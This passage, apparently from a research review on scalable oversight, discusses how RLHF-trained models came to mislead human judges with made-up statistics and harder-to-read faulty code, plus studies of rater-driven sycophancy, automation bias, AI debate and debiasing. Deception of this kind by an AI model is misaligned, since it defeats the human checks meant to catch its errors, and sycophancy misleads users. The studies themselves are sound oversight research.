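Judges approved of the output 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, even though the models were barely more accurate. A developer who relied on those judges would have greatly overestimated the improvement. On the reading task with the task-specific reward, the judges were wrong more than half the time.

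The decline does not seem to be due to carelessness or a few gullible judges. Judges spent slightly longer on programs after the model was trained (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. In each of the three comparisons, at least 71% of judges made more errors after training. The programming result is the weakest statistically, with ten judges and a p-value of 0.049.

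The outputs had changed in ways that suited the judges' habits. Before training, the reading model sometimes started by arguing for one answer and ended up defending the other, which was easy to catch. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One argument included made-up statistics, and a judge cited them as a reason for agreeing. Incorrect programs became harder to read, so judges relied more on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed.

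Wen and colleagues also trained models on correct verdicts instead of the flawed rewards. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the harm, and that optimisation alone would not have.

The judges would probably have done better with enough time to check. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, far too much to read in three minutes. But many people who rate chatbots have much the same problem. The percentages are of historical interest, because current models are far more capable than these two. Current models will make fewer mistakes on such tasks, though those mistakes may be harder to spot.

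### Causes other than raters

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) argue in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that raters are blamed too much for sycophancy. They used an AI grader to assess how far each answer in three sets of human comparisons agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In validation tests, the grader's judgments of inappropriate agreement matched those of human experts about 92% of the time.

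In many of the comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. In the rest, raters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in both Chatbot Arena and the Anthropic data, which includes the comparisons Sharma and colleagues used. In Community Alignment, a newer dataset with raters from five countries, they chose it only 52% of the time. Raters are right to reward agreement with a correct claim, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appears in such cases.

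Some of their detailed results are less reassuring. They calculate the share of comparisons in which raters chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which raters chose the less agreeable one. In Chatbot Arena, this margin was 14.2 points when users made valid factual claims and 23.4 points when they made invalid claims about morals or relationships. For those invalid claims, the margin was only 3.4 points in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The preference for agreeable answers therefore seems to depend on who the raters are and what they have to do, so it may be possible to collect labels without it.

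Raters may contribute substantially to sycophancy in the finished model even if their labels lean only weakly towards it. In the idealised example, a preference of 56% to 44% produced agreement 73% of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the labels but did not train models on them, so they could not measure any amplification.

Training can increase sycophancy even without human labels. In one experiment, researchers had an AI judge score a small Llama model's answers using guidelines that another AI had written to promote values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The request for the guidelines did not mention sycophancy, but the social harmony guidelines rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, models trained to promote these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9%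 for models trained to promote their opposites. At step 10, the difference was 0.3 percentage points. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to cause the problem. With 20 random values, the differences went in both directions, so the experiment does not show how common the problem is.

Information about the user can also make a finished model more sycophantic. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points when a short profile of the user came just before the question. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The result is weaker evidence about the origin of sycophancy than about its triggers, because the models may have learned to use such information from human feedback.

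Some sycophancy is present before the reward model has any influence. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 at the start of reinforcement learning, after pretraining and supervised training on example answers, either of which could have been the source. They add that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out, but the sycophancy remained.

In Shapira and colleagues' formula, the effects of earlier training and of the raters multiply, so sycophancy can't be split into a fixed percentage due to each. If the chatbot in the example had started out agreeing with the false belief 2% of the time instead of 20%, the same labels and the strongest optimisation in the table would have raised that rate to 18% instead of 73%. With unbiased labels, the rate would have stayed at 2% or 20%.

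## Does checking an AI's answer correct a judge's first impression of it?

Checking does not reliably correct a judge's first impression of an AI's answer, and it can strengthen a wrong one. In one experiment, people who researched each answer for about 20 minutes were no more accurate than the AI and, on average, became more confident in its wrong answers.

The judges misled by RLHF-trained models had little time to check each output. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave people more time and internet access. They were concerned with both confirmation bias and *automation bias*, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it. For example, a driver might follow the satnav past a "road closed" sign.

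### Twenty minutes of research on each answer

The researchers hired the 106 participants, who were freelancers in the UK, through Upwork. Over several weeks, each participant answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. For one question, participants had to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" from two Lojban sentences that differed by a single word. The researchers wrote or reworded the questions so that pasting them into a search engine would not turn up the answers.

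Participants gave a probability for each answer before they had any help, again after they read an answer and explanation from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and again after they searched online without using AI tools. They knew that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". GPT-4 argued for its own answer, a setup called open consultancy, and was right on 36 of the 48 questions. A random half of the participants also got guidelines, a list of six questions that GPT-4 suggested they research.

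Participants with guidelines were right 73% of the time and those without 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done at least as well by copying its answers. The experiment had a 90% chance of detecting a gain of about four questions out of 48, but it could have missed a smaller benefit.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and more confident still after their research. This happened in both groups even when GPT-4 was wrong, although confidence rose less than when it was right. In the second of two recruitment waves, participants earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer on top of $17.50 per question, and their confidence in the wrong answers still rose. A lack of reward for accuracy is therefore unlikely to explain the increase.

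### Why the guidelines did not help

Many of the guidelines were poor. For each of the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, Recchia and colleagues asked an expert which guidelines would probably lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. The experts approved only 39% of the guidelines, and 55% of those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. *Confirmation bias*, an extended version of the paper (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), gives the ratings for each question, which imply that 10 of the 18 guidelines on surgery were useful, but only four of the 18 on Lojban.

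Every question had at least one useful guideline, but participants had to recognise it and find the answer to it in fields they mostly knew nothing about. GPT-4 also wrote the guidelines for checking its own answers, so if it got a question wrong because it overlooked something, it may well have overlooked the same thing when suggesting what to research.

Some participants also used the guidelines in a way that could not expose certain errors. One described researching each guideline and treating a match between the result and the AI's answer as a sign that the answer was right. But a wrong answer can contain many true statements. If an AI defines hearsay correctly but applies the wrong exception, someone who looks up the definition will find that it matches the AI's.

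The guidelines may even have done some harm. Participants who had them moved towards GPT-4's wrong answers as much as the others, but less towards its right ones. In the first wave, of 67 people, those with guidelines were also slightly less accurate (72% against 74%). This difference disappeared in the second wave, of 39 people, after the researchers introduced the bonus and told participants they could stop early if more searching would not help. The second wave was small and the researchers changed several things at once, so the improvement may not have been due to the bonus.

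### Would an unbiased judge have become more confident too?

Recchia and colleagues think participants showed confirmation bias by becoming more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. Participants' explanations are some evidence for this. Several had found nothing that contradicted the AI and took this as a reason to trust it. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

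However, it can be rational to become more confident after a search finds nothing. Suppose a judge knows that an AI is right 75% of the time, so the odds that its answer is right are 3:1. Suppose also that a search finds no contradiction for 90% of the AI's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. If the judge's search finds none, Bayes' rule gives:

odds after = 3 × 0.9/0.7 = 3.86

The judge's confidence should therefore rise from 75% to 79%. Even if she has no bias, her confidence will rise this way on 70% of the AI's wrong answers. A participant who found nothing against GPT-4's answer and became slightly more confident may have been reasoning well, but another participant was wrong to think that 100% confidence would have been justified.

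This example explains why an unbiased judge would become more confident in some wrong answers, but not why confidence in wrong answers would rise on average. On the other 30% of wrong answers, the search finds a contradiction, and the odds fall to 3 × 0.1/0.3 = 1, a probability of 50%. Averaged over all wrong answers, the judge's confidence falls from 75% to about 71%.

A judge who knows how often each possible finding turns up for right answers and for wrong ones, and who updates by Bayes' rule, cannot become more confident in wrong answers on average. This holds for any search and any starting confidence. Average confidence in wrong answers rose in the experiment, so participants must have misjudged how strongly their findings counted for or against an answer.

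Confirmation bias would explain that, but so would misleading sources, which people can mistakenly trust without wanting or expecting a particular answer. There were only 12 wrong answers, and a source that misled GPT-4 in training could also have misled the people who checked its answers. Searching can mislead people even when no AI is involved. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*, found that searching online to check false news stories could increase belief in them by about 20%, mainly among people whose search engines returned low-quality information.

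Aslett and colleagues could compare people who searched with people who did not, but Recchia and colleagues had no group that gave a third probability without doing research. Some of the rise may therefore have come from rereading GPT-4's explanation or thinking about it longer.

Better data could separate these explanations. Participants recorded their screens as they worked, so experts who had not seen GPT-4's answers could rate how strongly the pages each person found supported either option. An unbiased judge would respond as much to a page that contradicted the AI as to an equally strong one that supported it. To test whether GPT-4's answer affected what people looked for, researchers could randomly assign people to see its answer, an argument for the opposite answer, or neither, then compare their searches. Attributing the same answer to a human expert would show whether people defer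 to machines in particular (automation bias) or to any source they think is usually right.

The researchers had ten people answer the questions using only web searches, without seeing GPT-4's answers. They were right 73% of the time, about as often as everyone else, and the best two, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 participants in the main experiment. The group was small and not randomly assigned, so its results cannot show that seeing the AI's answer does harm, but they suggest that the searches contained useful information.

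Suppose the participants' mistakes were independent of GPT-4's. A judge who knew both verdicts should then be 89% sure of GPT-4's answer when the verdicts matched and 53% sure when they differed. She would still side with GPT-4 every time, so her accuracy would be 75%, but her average confidence in its wrong answers would drop to about 62%. The participants' failure to beat GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence of bias, and their growing confidence in its mistakes is stronger. The mistakes probably overlapped, since some questions would have been hard for both, and the drop would then be smaller.

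Checks like this become less useful as the AI improves. If the AI were right 95% of the time and searches were no better than in the first example, a judge who found a contradiction should still be 86% sure that the AI was right, and she would need much stronger evidence to overrule it.

### Questioning the AI

Before the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues tested whether people could find an AI's mistakes by questioning it. They recruited 192 people through Prolific and gave everyone four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. Participants could chat with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked but could not look anything up elsewhere. They typically spent about seven minutes on each question. The researchers call the answer GPT-3.5 gave when asked directly its "guess", and this guess was right for three of each person's four questions.

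Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% after it, but they would have done better by always deferring to GPT-3.5, which scored 75%. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that GPT-3.5 had guessed wrong, but their overall score implies that they failed to correctly answer roughly 100 of the 576 that it had guessed right.

In 20 of the 72 successes, GPT-3.5 supported the right answer during the chat, so the participant did not have to overrule it. In 40 others, participants caught it contradicting itself, worked out the answer from several of its replies, or did both. Catching contradictions would not work on a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

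Half the participants first read two arguments by GPT-3.5, one for each answer. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the two groups' improvement over their initial guesses did not differ reliably. Reading both arguments made people defer less to GPT-3.5's guess. The odds they gave to the guess typically rose about threefold, compared with fivefold for the others, and they were more accurate when the guess was wrong.

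That benefit is easy to miss in the overall result because only a quarter of the guesses were wrong. If reading both arguments raised accuracy on the wrongly guessed questions by 16 percentage points and made no difference to the rest, overall accuracy would rise by only four points. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds up, it is promising for multi-round debate, in which the two sides also answer each other.

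People who read the arguments had Brier scores about 14% worse than those who didn't. Those who didn't were more confident in GPT-3.5, which helped their scores because GPT-3.5 was usually right. With an AI that was wrong more often, the same confidence could have made their scores worse.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

An earlier experiment had more encouraging results. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable model from Anthropic. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge. The others came from QuALITY, a reading test, and people had five minutes to answer each question about a story of around 5,000 words.

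| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

Participants thought they had benefited from cross-examining the model, for example by asking about each answer separately and restarting the conversation in between. But Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and found that, on MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages for questions they got right and 5.6 for those they got wrong. They were most accurate when they sent none. In a replication with a stronger model, participants also made more mistakes when their conversations were longer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered on their own when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

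People could match the result in the table by copying the model whenever they do not know the answer, without evaluating anything it says. The questions had four options, so someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 57%, as people did on their own. If she instead copies the model on the questions she does not know, and it is right on 57% of those, she will score 43% + (57% × 57%), or about 75%.

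The match is partly luck. The model was probably less accurate on questions people found hard, in which case deferring to it would have helped them less. Participants also sent about five messages per question, so many of them did more than copy its answers. Harder questions may have led to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so we can't conclude from the transcripts that questioning the model made people less accurate. Recchia and colleagues claim only that deferring may explain some of the gain.

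The strategy becomes less valuable as models improve. With a model that is right on 95% of questions, the same person would add only about two percentage points, and she would add nothing if the model already knew everything she knew. She would still accept every mistake on questions she could not answer herself, which are the mistakes that scalable oversight is meant to catch.

This strategy cannot explain the gain on QuALITY, because participants had no prior knowledge of the stories. Their accuracy was also unrelated to the number of messages. According to Bowman and colleagues, participants asked the model for quotations or noted distinctive words in its replies, then searched the story for them. This check seems to have worked, perhaps because the story was on the screen and contained the answer. The freelancers who researched law and surgery had to decide which sources to believe and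 how those sources applied to the case.

Bowman and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept. The results for each task come from only four people, after the researchers excluded a fifth person who had beaten the model without help. The researchers also told participants the correct answer after each question, which let them learn when to trust the model. A rater normally gets no such feedback, because nobody knows the answer yet.

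### When adding a person makes the AI less accurate

People who work with an AI often do worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people, an AI and the two together. On average, people did 0.64 standard deviations better with an AI than without one, but the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

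The effect of combining people with an AI depended heavily on which performed better alone. Adding the AI improved on people's performance by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but adding people reduced the AI's performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better. In one set of experiments with the same design and interface, people identified fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, an AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%.

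Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The results with GPT-3.5 look much like those for hotel reviews. People alone scored 55%, the AI scored 75%, and people who had questioned the AI scored 71%. This is discouraging for scalable oversight, which is meant for tasks where the AI knows more than its judges.

Results varied a lot between experiments, and all of the experiments date from before the second half of 2023. Recchia and colleagues note that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear overall gain or loss. But in more than 95% of the human–AI systems, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input, which is how a human judge would normally use an AI's answer.

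Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations and confidence ratings from the AI made no reliable difference on average. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) suggests that their effect may depend on what else raters see. In that study, raters checked whether sentences were factually correct, and the results covered cases where the AI was relatively unsure. Raters relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict together with its confidence, or with its evidence and reasoning. Showing only the evidence or only search results did not have this effect. But raters who saw only search results did no better than unaided raters even when the AI was right, so they may have ignored the search results.

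## Do debates between AIs bring judges with strong beliefs closer to the truth?

Debates probably bring judges with strong beliefs closer to the truth, but only modestly. In an experiment with people who held opposing beliefs about Covid-19, both groups were about seven percentage points more accurate in judging claims about the disease after two AIs had debated them. Debate worked better than a single AI adviser, mainly because fewer judges gave up right answers. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether debate can overcome a strong belief, because the judges' beliefs had little to do with how often they were wrong.

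The people who researched GPT-4's answers had to find its mistakes themselves. In a debate, an opponent looks for the mistakes, and the judge only has to decide whether the objections are sound.

### Debates about a text the judge has not read

Two earlier experiments tested debate on reading comprehension. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had debaters argue about a passage that they could read and the judge could not. When people did the debating, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single consultant. The researchers thought more careful judges would have avoided many of the errors in debates, but not the errors in consultancy. Two of the researchers judged 36 of the debates and got every one right. Without them, accuracy in debates would have been about 81%.

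Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with a baseline of 60%. Judges also did better when the researchers optimised the debaters to be persuasive.

These judges had never read the story and had no reason to care which answer was right, and both debaters could consult the text that contained the answer. But someone judging a claim about vaccines may have held a view on vaccines for years, and the evidence is spread over many studies of uneven quality.

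### Sceptics and believers judge Covid-19 claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 Americans and chose as judges 34 people with mainstream views on Covid-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. These included claims that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks and that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure to the virus.

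Judges first marked a claim as true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In a debate, one copy of GPT-4o then argued over three rounds that the claim was true and another that it was false, and the judge could question either copy in each round. In consultancy, a single copy argued for a randomly assigned side and was told to put winning ahead of "absolute honesty". After either format, judges marked the claim and rated their confidence again.

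The AIs could cite web pages that supported their side, including misinformation for the false side, but the judges could not look anything up. The researchers found accurate sources easily and often had to search harder for misleading ones, so the true side may have had better material. This imbalance is realistic for many claims about Covid-19, but not for questions with little evidence.

There were 448 sessions of each kind, lasting about 11 minutes on average. The table gives percentages of sessions. (Some figures in the last two columns come from combining the published ones.)

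| Judges and method | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 15.5% | 8.6% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 19.9% | 14.9% |
| All, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 16.5% | 9.6% |
| All, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 17.6% | 19.0% |

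In the debates, judges corrected 74 wrong verdicts and abandoned 43 right ones. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. For the sceptics alone, the numbers were 38 and 23, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

The results for sceptics were clearer when Rahman and colleagues weighted each judge's confidence by whether the verdict was right, so that a judge who became less sure of a wrong answer counted as having moved towards the truth. By this measure, sceptics moved towards the truth in 60% of debates and 50% of consultancies, a statistically significant difference.

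The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, adds human judgments of claims about climate change. It reports a 4–10% advantage for debate over consultancy across the two subjects. The advantage on Covid-19 claims was 10 points, so the 4% figure presumably comes from the climate claims. If so, debate also outperformed consultancy on climate claims, but by less than half as much.

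### Why debate beat the single adviser

The table shows that debate was no better than consultancy at correcting mistakes. Mainstream judges went from wrong to right in about 15% of sessions with either method, and sceptics did so slightly more often in consultancy than in debate. The methods differed in how often judges went from right to wrong, which happened to mainstream judges in 23% of consultancies but only 9% of debates.

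Consultancy makes judges likely to give up right answers, because in half the sessions an AI argues for the false answer and nobody replies. In those sessions, judges who had started with the right answer gave it up 51% of the time, compared with 15% in debates. However, judges were also less likely to correct their mistakes in debates. Judges who had started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when a consultant argued for the right one, but only 45% of the time in debates, where they also heard the case for the false answer.

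Deference to the consultant fits Rahman and colleagues' figures better than their own explanation for consultancy's poor results. They write that a consultant who agrees with the judge often reinforces the judge's belief, and that disagreement "frequently triggers resistance". But judges changed their answer in 14% of sessions when the consultant agreed with them and in 60% when it disagreed. By the end, they sided with the consultant in 73% of all sessions, although it had been assigned its position at random.

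Mainstream judges were more likely than sceptics to switch to the answer of a consultant who disagreed with them (66% of sessions, compared with 52%). When the consultant was wrong, mainstream judges who had started with the right answer kept it 40% of the time, compared with 61% for sceptics. People who distrust official advice on vaccines may also be warier of a confident AI, but the experiment did not test this.

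The paper's most prominent result is debate's 15.2-point advantage over consultancy among mainstream judges. But debate itself improved their accuracy by 6.9 points, almost exactly as much as it improved the sceptics'. Most of the remaining advantage exists because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate.

Consultancy is also an easy baseline for debate to beat when the consultant is wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth and in 37% when it did not. If they responded the same way to a consultant that was right 70% of the time, they would be right in 70% of sessions (0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 37%), the same as with debate. Open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it believes, would be a harder baseline to beat if the AI were right more than 70% of the time.

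The easier comparison, with a consultant randomly assigned a side, has some justification because scalable oversight is meant for situations in which nobody can be sure that the AI is reliable or honest. It shows how far a consultant can mislead judges. However, it can't show whether debate or an ordinary chatbot leads to more accurate verdicts, which a developer choosing between them would want to know.

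### Did the judges' beliefs get in the way?

Across all sessions, mainstream judges were right 64% of the time before any help, and sceptics were right 61% of the time. If scepticism had distorted people's judgments of these claims, the sceptics should have started out much less accurate. People who think masks are useless can easily accept that cloth masks are worse than surgical ones, and neither group has an obvious reason to want it to be true that men have more antibodies.

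The researchers selected claims that people might judge according to their beliefs, and matched each judge with claims related to the survey questions. But a belief can affect a judgment without making it wrong. A sceptic who doubts every claim that a treatment works will be right about the treatments that failed. The researchers could test whether debate overcomes prior beliefs by separating each judge's claims into those where the truth fits the judge's beliefs and those where it doesn't. If debate helps judges only when the truth fits their beliefs, an average over both kinds of claim could hide this.

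The judges' initial confidence ratings come closest to such a test, because a judge who is sure of a claim has a strong belief about it, whatever their general views. In debates, judges who started out wrong corrected themselves 62% of the time if their initial confidence was low (up to 40), 50% if it was moderate and 33% if it was 70 or higher. With a consultant, even one assigned at random, the most confident judges corrected 42% of their mistakes. The difference between 33% and 42% could be due to chance, but these results provide no evidence that debate corrects firmly held mistakes better than a consultant does.

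Judges who began with high confidence were right more often than those who began with low confidence (69% of the time against 53%), so this evidence alone is not enough to call them stubborn. They had some reason to keep their views, though less than they thought.

The evidence that debate beats consultancy for sceptics is also weaker than the abstract implies. The 4.7% accuracy gain it reports for sceptics is the gap between their final accuracy after debate (69.0%) and after consultancy (64.3%), not the amount by which debate improved their accuracy. The text gives a p-value of 0.2 for this gap, which is not significant, but a figure caption gives p < 0.01. The session counts support the text, since they are compatible with anything from a 4-point disadvantage for debate to a 14-point advantage. The true uncertainty is larger because each judge took part in several sessions. Sceptics were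 also 2.7 points more accurate at the start of the debate sessions than at the start of the consultancy sessions, so debate improved their accuracy by only two points more than consultancy did.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate evens out the performance of mainstream judges and sceptics, whereas consultancy favours sceptics. They tested this with a regression that allowed for repeated judgments by the same person. Mainstream judges' odds of reaching a right verdict were 0.70 times those of sceptics in consultancy and 1.10 times in debate. However, the difference between these ratios was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), so the idea remains a plausible guess.

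The whole comparison between debate and consultancy is also weakened because the researchers did not assign judges to the two methods at random. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The judges in the debates were therefore more practised and probably more careful. They were barely more accurate before the debates began, but this doesn't rule out an advantage, because care in weighing arguments would affect accuracy only once the judges had arguments to weigh.

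Comparing the same 51 people in both methods would remove the effect of selection, but not of practice. A new experiment could randomise the order of the methods. Until someone does one or the other, part of the 10-point gap may come from the judges' selection or practice rather than from debate. The 6.9-point rise from before to after the debates is more reliable because it compares people with themselves. A control group that reread the claim and thought about it for 11 minutes would still help to show how much of that rise came from the arguments.

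### Confidence after a debate

Judges remained overconfident with both methods, especially when they said they were more than 80% sure. Debate still improved their Brier score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose about twice as much with a consultant (20.0%) as in a debate (9.9%).

A judge who always states 50% confidence scores 0.25. Before they got any help, the judges scored worse than that. Debate improved their scores to slightly better than 0.25, while consultancy made their scores even worse than they were at the start.

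The comparison with 0.25 assumes that a rating of 70 means a 70% chance of being right. Judges first chose between true and false, so a rating under 50 would mean that they thought the answer they rejected was more likely. Yet in 115 of the 896 sessions, judges began with a rating of 40 or less, and they were right in 53% of those sessions. Most of these judges probably used a low number to mean that they were guessing. A judge who rates a pure guess at 20 will score 0.34 on average, instead of the 0.25 they would get with a rating of 50.

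Ratings like these are so few that they would raise the overall score by only about 0.01, which cannot account for the 0.335 after consultancy. But debate's lead over the constant 50% is only 0.019, which could be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that debate left judges better calibrated than consultancy did, though it is again unclear whether the more careful judges were responsible.

The initial ratings are also useful to a developer who wants to weight labels by confidence. In about half of the sessions, judges rated their confidence at 70 or higher, and they were right 69% of the time. Judges with moderate confidence were right 56% of the time, hardly more often than those who were guessing. High ratings were therefore somewhat informative, but the developer could have treated all ratings below 70 as much the same.

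### When people think the AI is on the other side

Mainstream judges deferred to an AI that gave them no political reason to distrust it. They may defer less as politicians and commentators accuse chatbots of bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested the effect of such accusations in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, though with a single AI trying to persuade people and no opponent.

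The 2,144 American participants each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control is beneficial. They talked to GPT-4.1 for three rounds, and it tried to persuade them of the economists' view while remaining truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the opposing party. A stronger warning also described possible political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and showed a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Another group read about bias in general, with no mention of a side, and a control group read nothing.

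In the control group, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger warning it fell by 0.86, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The milder warning reduced it by 23%. In the control group, 34% of people gave up their view completely, compared with 22% of those who got the stronger warning. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them to begin with, but the warnings had similar effects on both.

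People who got the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, although the researchers had expected that they might stop listening. DiGiuseppe and Robison see this as a sign of motivated reasoning. The result resembles Little and Nunnari's finding that people read information with more bias when they have a case to argue.

An impartial person would also trust the AI less after such a warning, and question it more closely. A warning that doesn't say which way the AI is biased gives less reason to discount any particular claim, and it reduced persuasion less. The experiment shows that the warnings reduced persuasion, but it doesn't show that people overreacted to them.

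Distrust made people less accurate here, at least by the economists' standard, because the AI was defending the consensus view. If the AI had argued for falsehoods, the same distrust would have protected them. Distrust may have helped the Covid-19 sceptics when a consultant was wrong.

Debate might reduce this problem. If both debaters are copies of the same model, a judge who distrusts its maker has no obvious reason to discount one copy more than the other, and can still compare their arguments. But judges could also decide that the copy arguing against their party shows the model's real opinion, or that the whole debate is rigged. No experiment described here showed judges these warnings before a debate, so it is unclear which would happen. For now, a developer who collects verdicts from the public should expect the AI's reputation to affect them, even if the arguments stay the same.

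### Debaters who argue better

In theory, debate works because a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. The Covid-19 experiment tested this with debaters that were told to win but not trained on the judges' verdicts. Such training might have taught them which false arguments these judges tend to accept. Irving and Askell worried about this kind of result, in which honest debaters win an experiment because the dishonest ones lack practice.

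Judges can also respond to things other than the evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that, among 369 judges, how the debaters argued moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points, whichever side was right. An effect that large would matter in the Covid-19 debates, where the total gain in accuracy was 6.9 points.

Models may also adapt to what a judge believes. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) told models about a judge who would probably disagree with the models' own view of a contested question, then let them choose which side to defend. The models tended to choose the side they expected the judge to favour. In consultancy, a sceptic would then hear only the sceptical case, from an AI that might have argued the opposite to someone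 else. In a debate, the opponent would have to argue the other side, so the judge would hear both. This is an advantage of debate for judges with strong beliefs, but the Covid-19 experiment could not show it because the researchers assigned the sides.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and models have become far more capable since, though their persuasive power may not have grown as fast. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite 2025 research by Hackenburg and colleagues indicating that newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, were only slightly more persuasive than other models. That research tested conversations rather than debates and included none of this year's models, so it may understate how persuasive a current model could be when defending a false claim against an opponent.

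A lone AI consultant arguing for a wrong answer would be more dangerous if it were more persuasive. The effect of persuasiveness on debate is harder to predict, because both debaters would become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues found that persuasive debaters helped judges, but their debaters argued about a text that contained the answer. In a debate about Covid-19, a skilled advocate for the false side could choose among real studies with conflicting results, and a judge without access to those studies would struggle to tell which ones were sound.

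Whether 70% accuracy is enough for training depends on how often judges get the same claims wrong. The Covid-19 experiment produced fewer than four debate verdicts per claim on average, too few to tell which claims most judges would get wrong. Having 50 sceptics and 50 mainstream judges watch the same debate about each of 20 claims would show whether a larger panel corrects individual judges' errors.

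## Which changes to the judge or the task reduce bias?

Payment for accuracy, short training courses and certain specific instructions have all reduced bias in experiments. A general instruction to be fair did little in the best-known test. Few of these experiments involved people rating AI answers. A remedy for one kind of error can fail to reduce another. For example, paying a rater to be accurate will not help if she believes something false and has no way to check.

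### Imagining the opposite result

In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston returned to the experiment in which students preferred whichever death-penalty study agreed with them. They told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had found the opposite.

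The students told to be unbiased favoured studies that supported their views about as much as students who got no extra instruction. Those told to consider the opposite showed little sign of bias, and their views did not become more extreme. This instruction probably worked better because it gave students a specific check to make, whereas most people already think they are being fair, so telling them to be fair gives them nothing new to do.

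A developer could easily adapt the check for raters. A rater who likes an answer saying school closures achieved nothing would ask herself whether she would accept evidence of the same quality for the claim that closures worked.

The check can also overcorrect, because a judge's prior knowledge can be a good reason to put slightly more trust in a study that agrees with it. The instruction is therefore better suited to judging how well an answer supports its claims than to judging whether those claims are true.

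Asking people for too many alternatives can increase bias. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) studied hindsight bias, the feeling that an outcome was predictable all along. People who had to list ten ways events could have turned out differently showed more of this bias than people who listed two. Ten were hard to think of, and people seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that no other outcome was likely.

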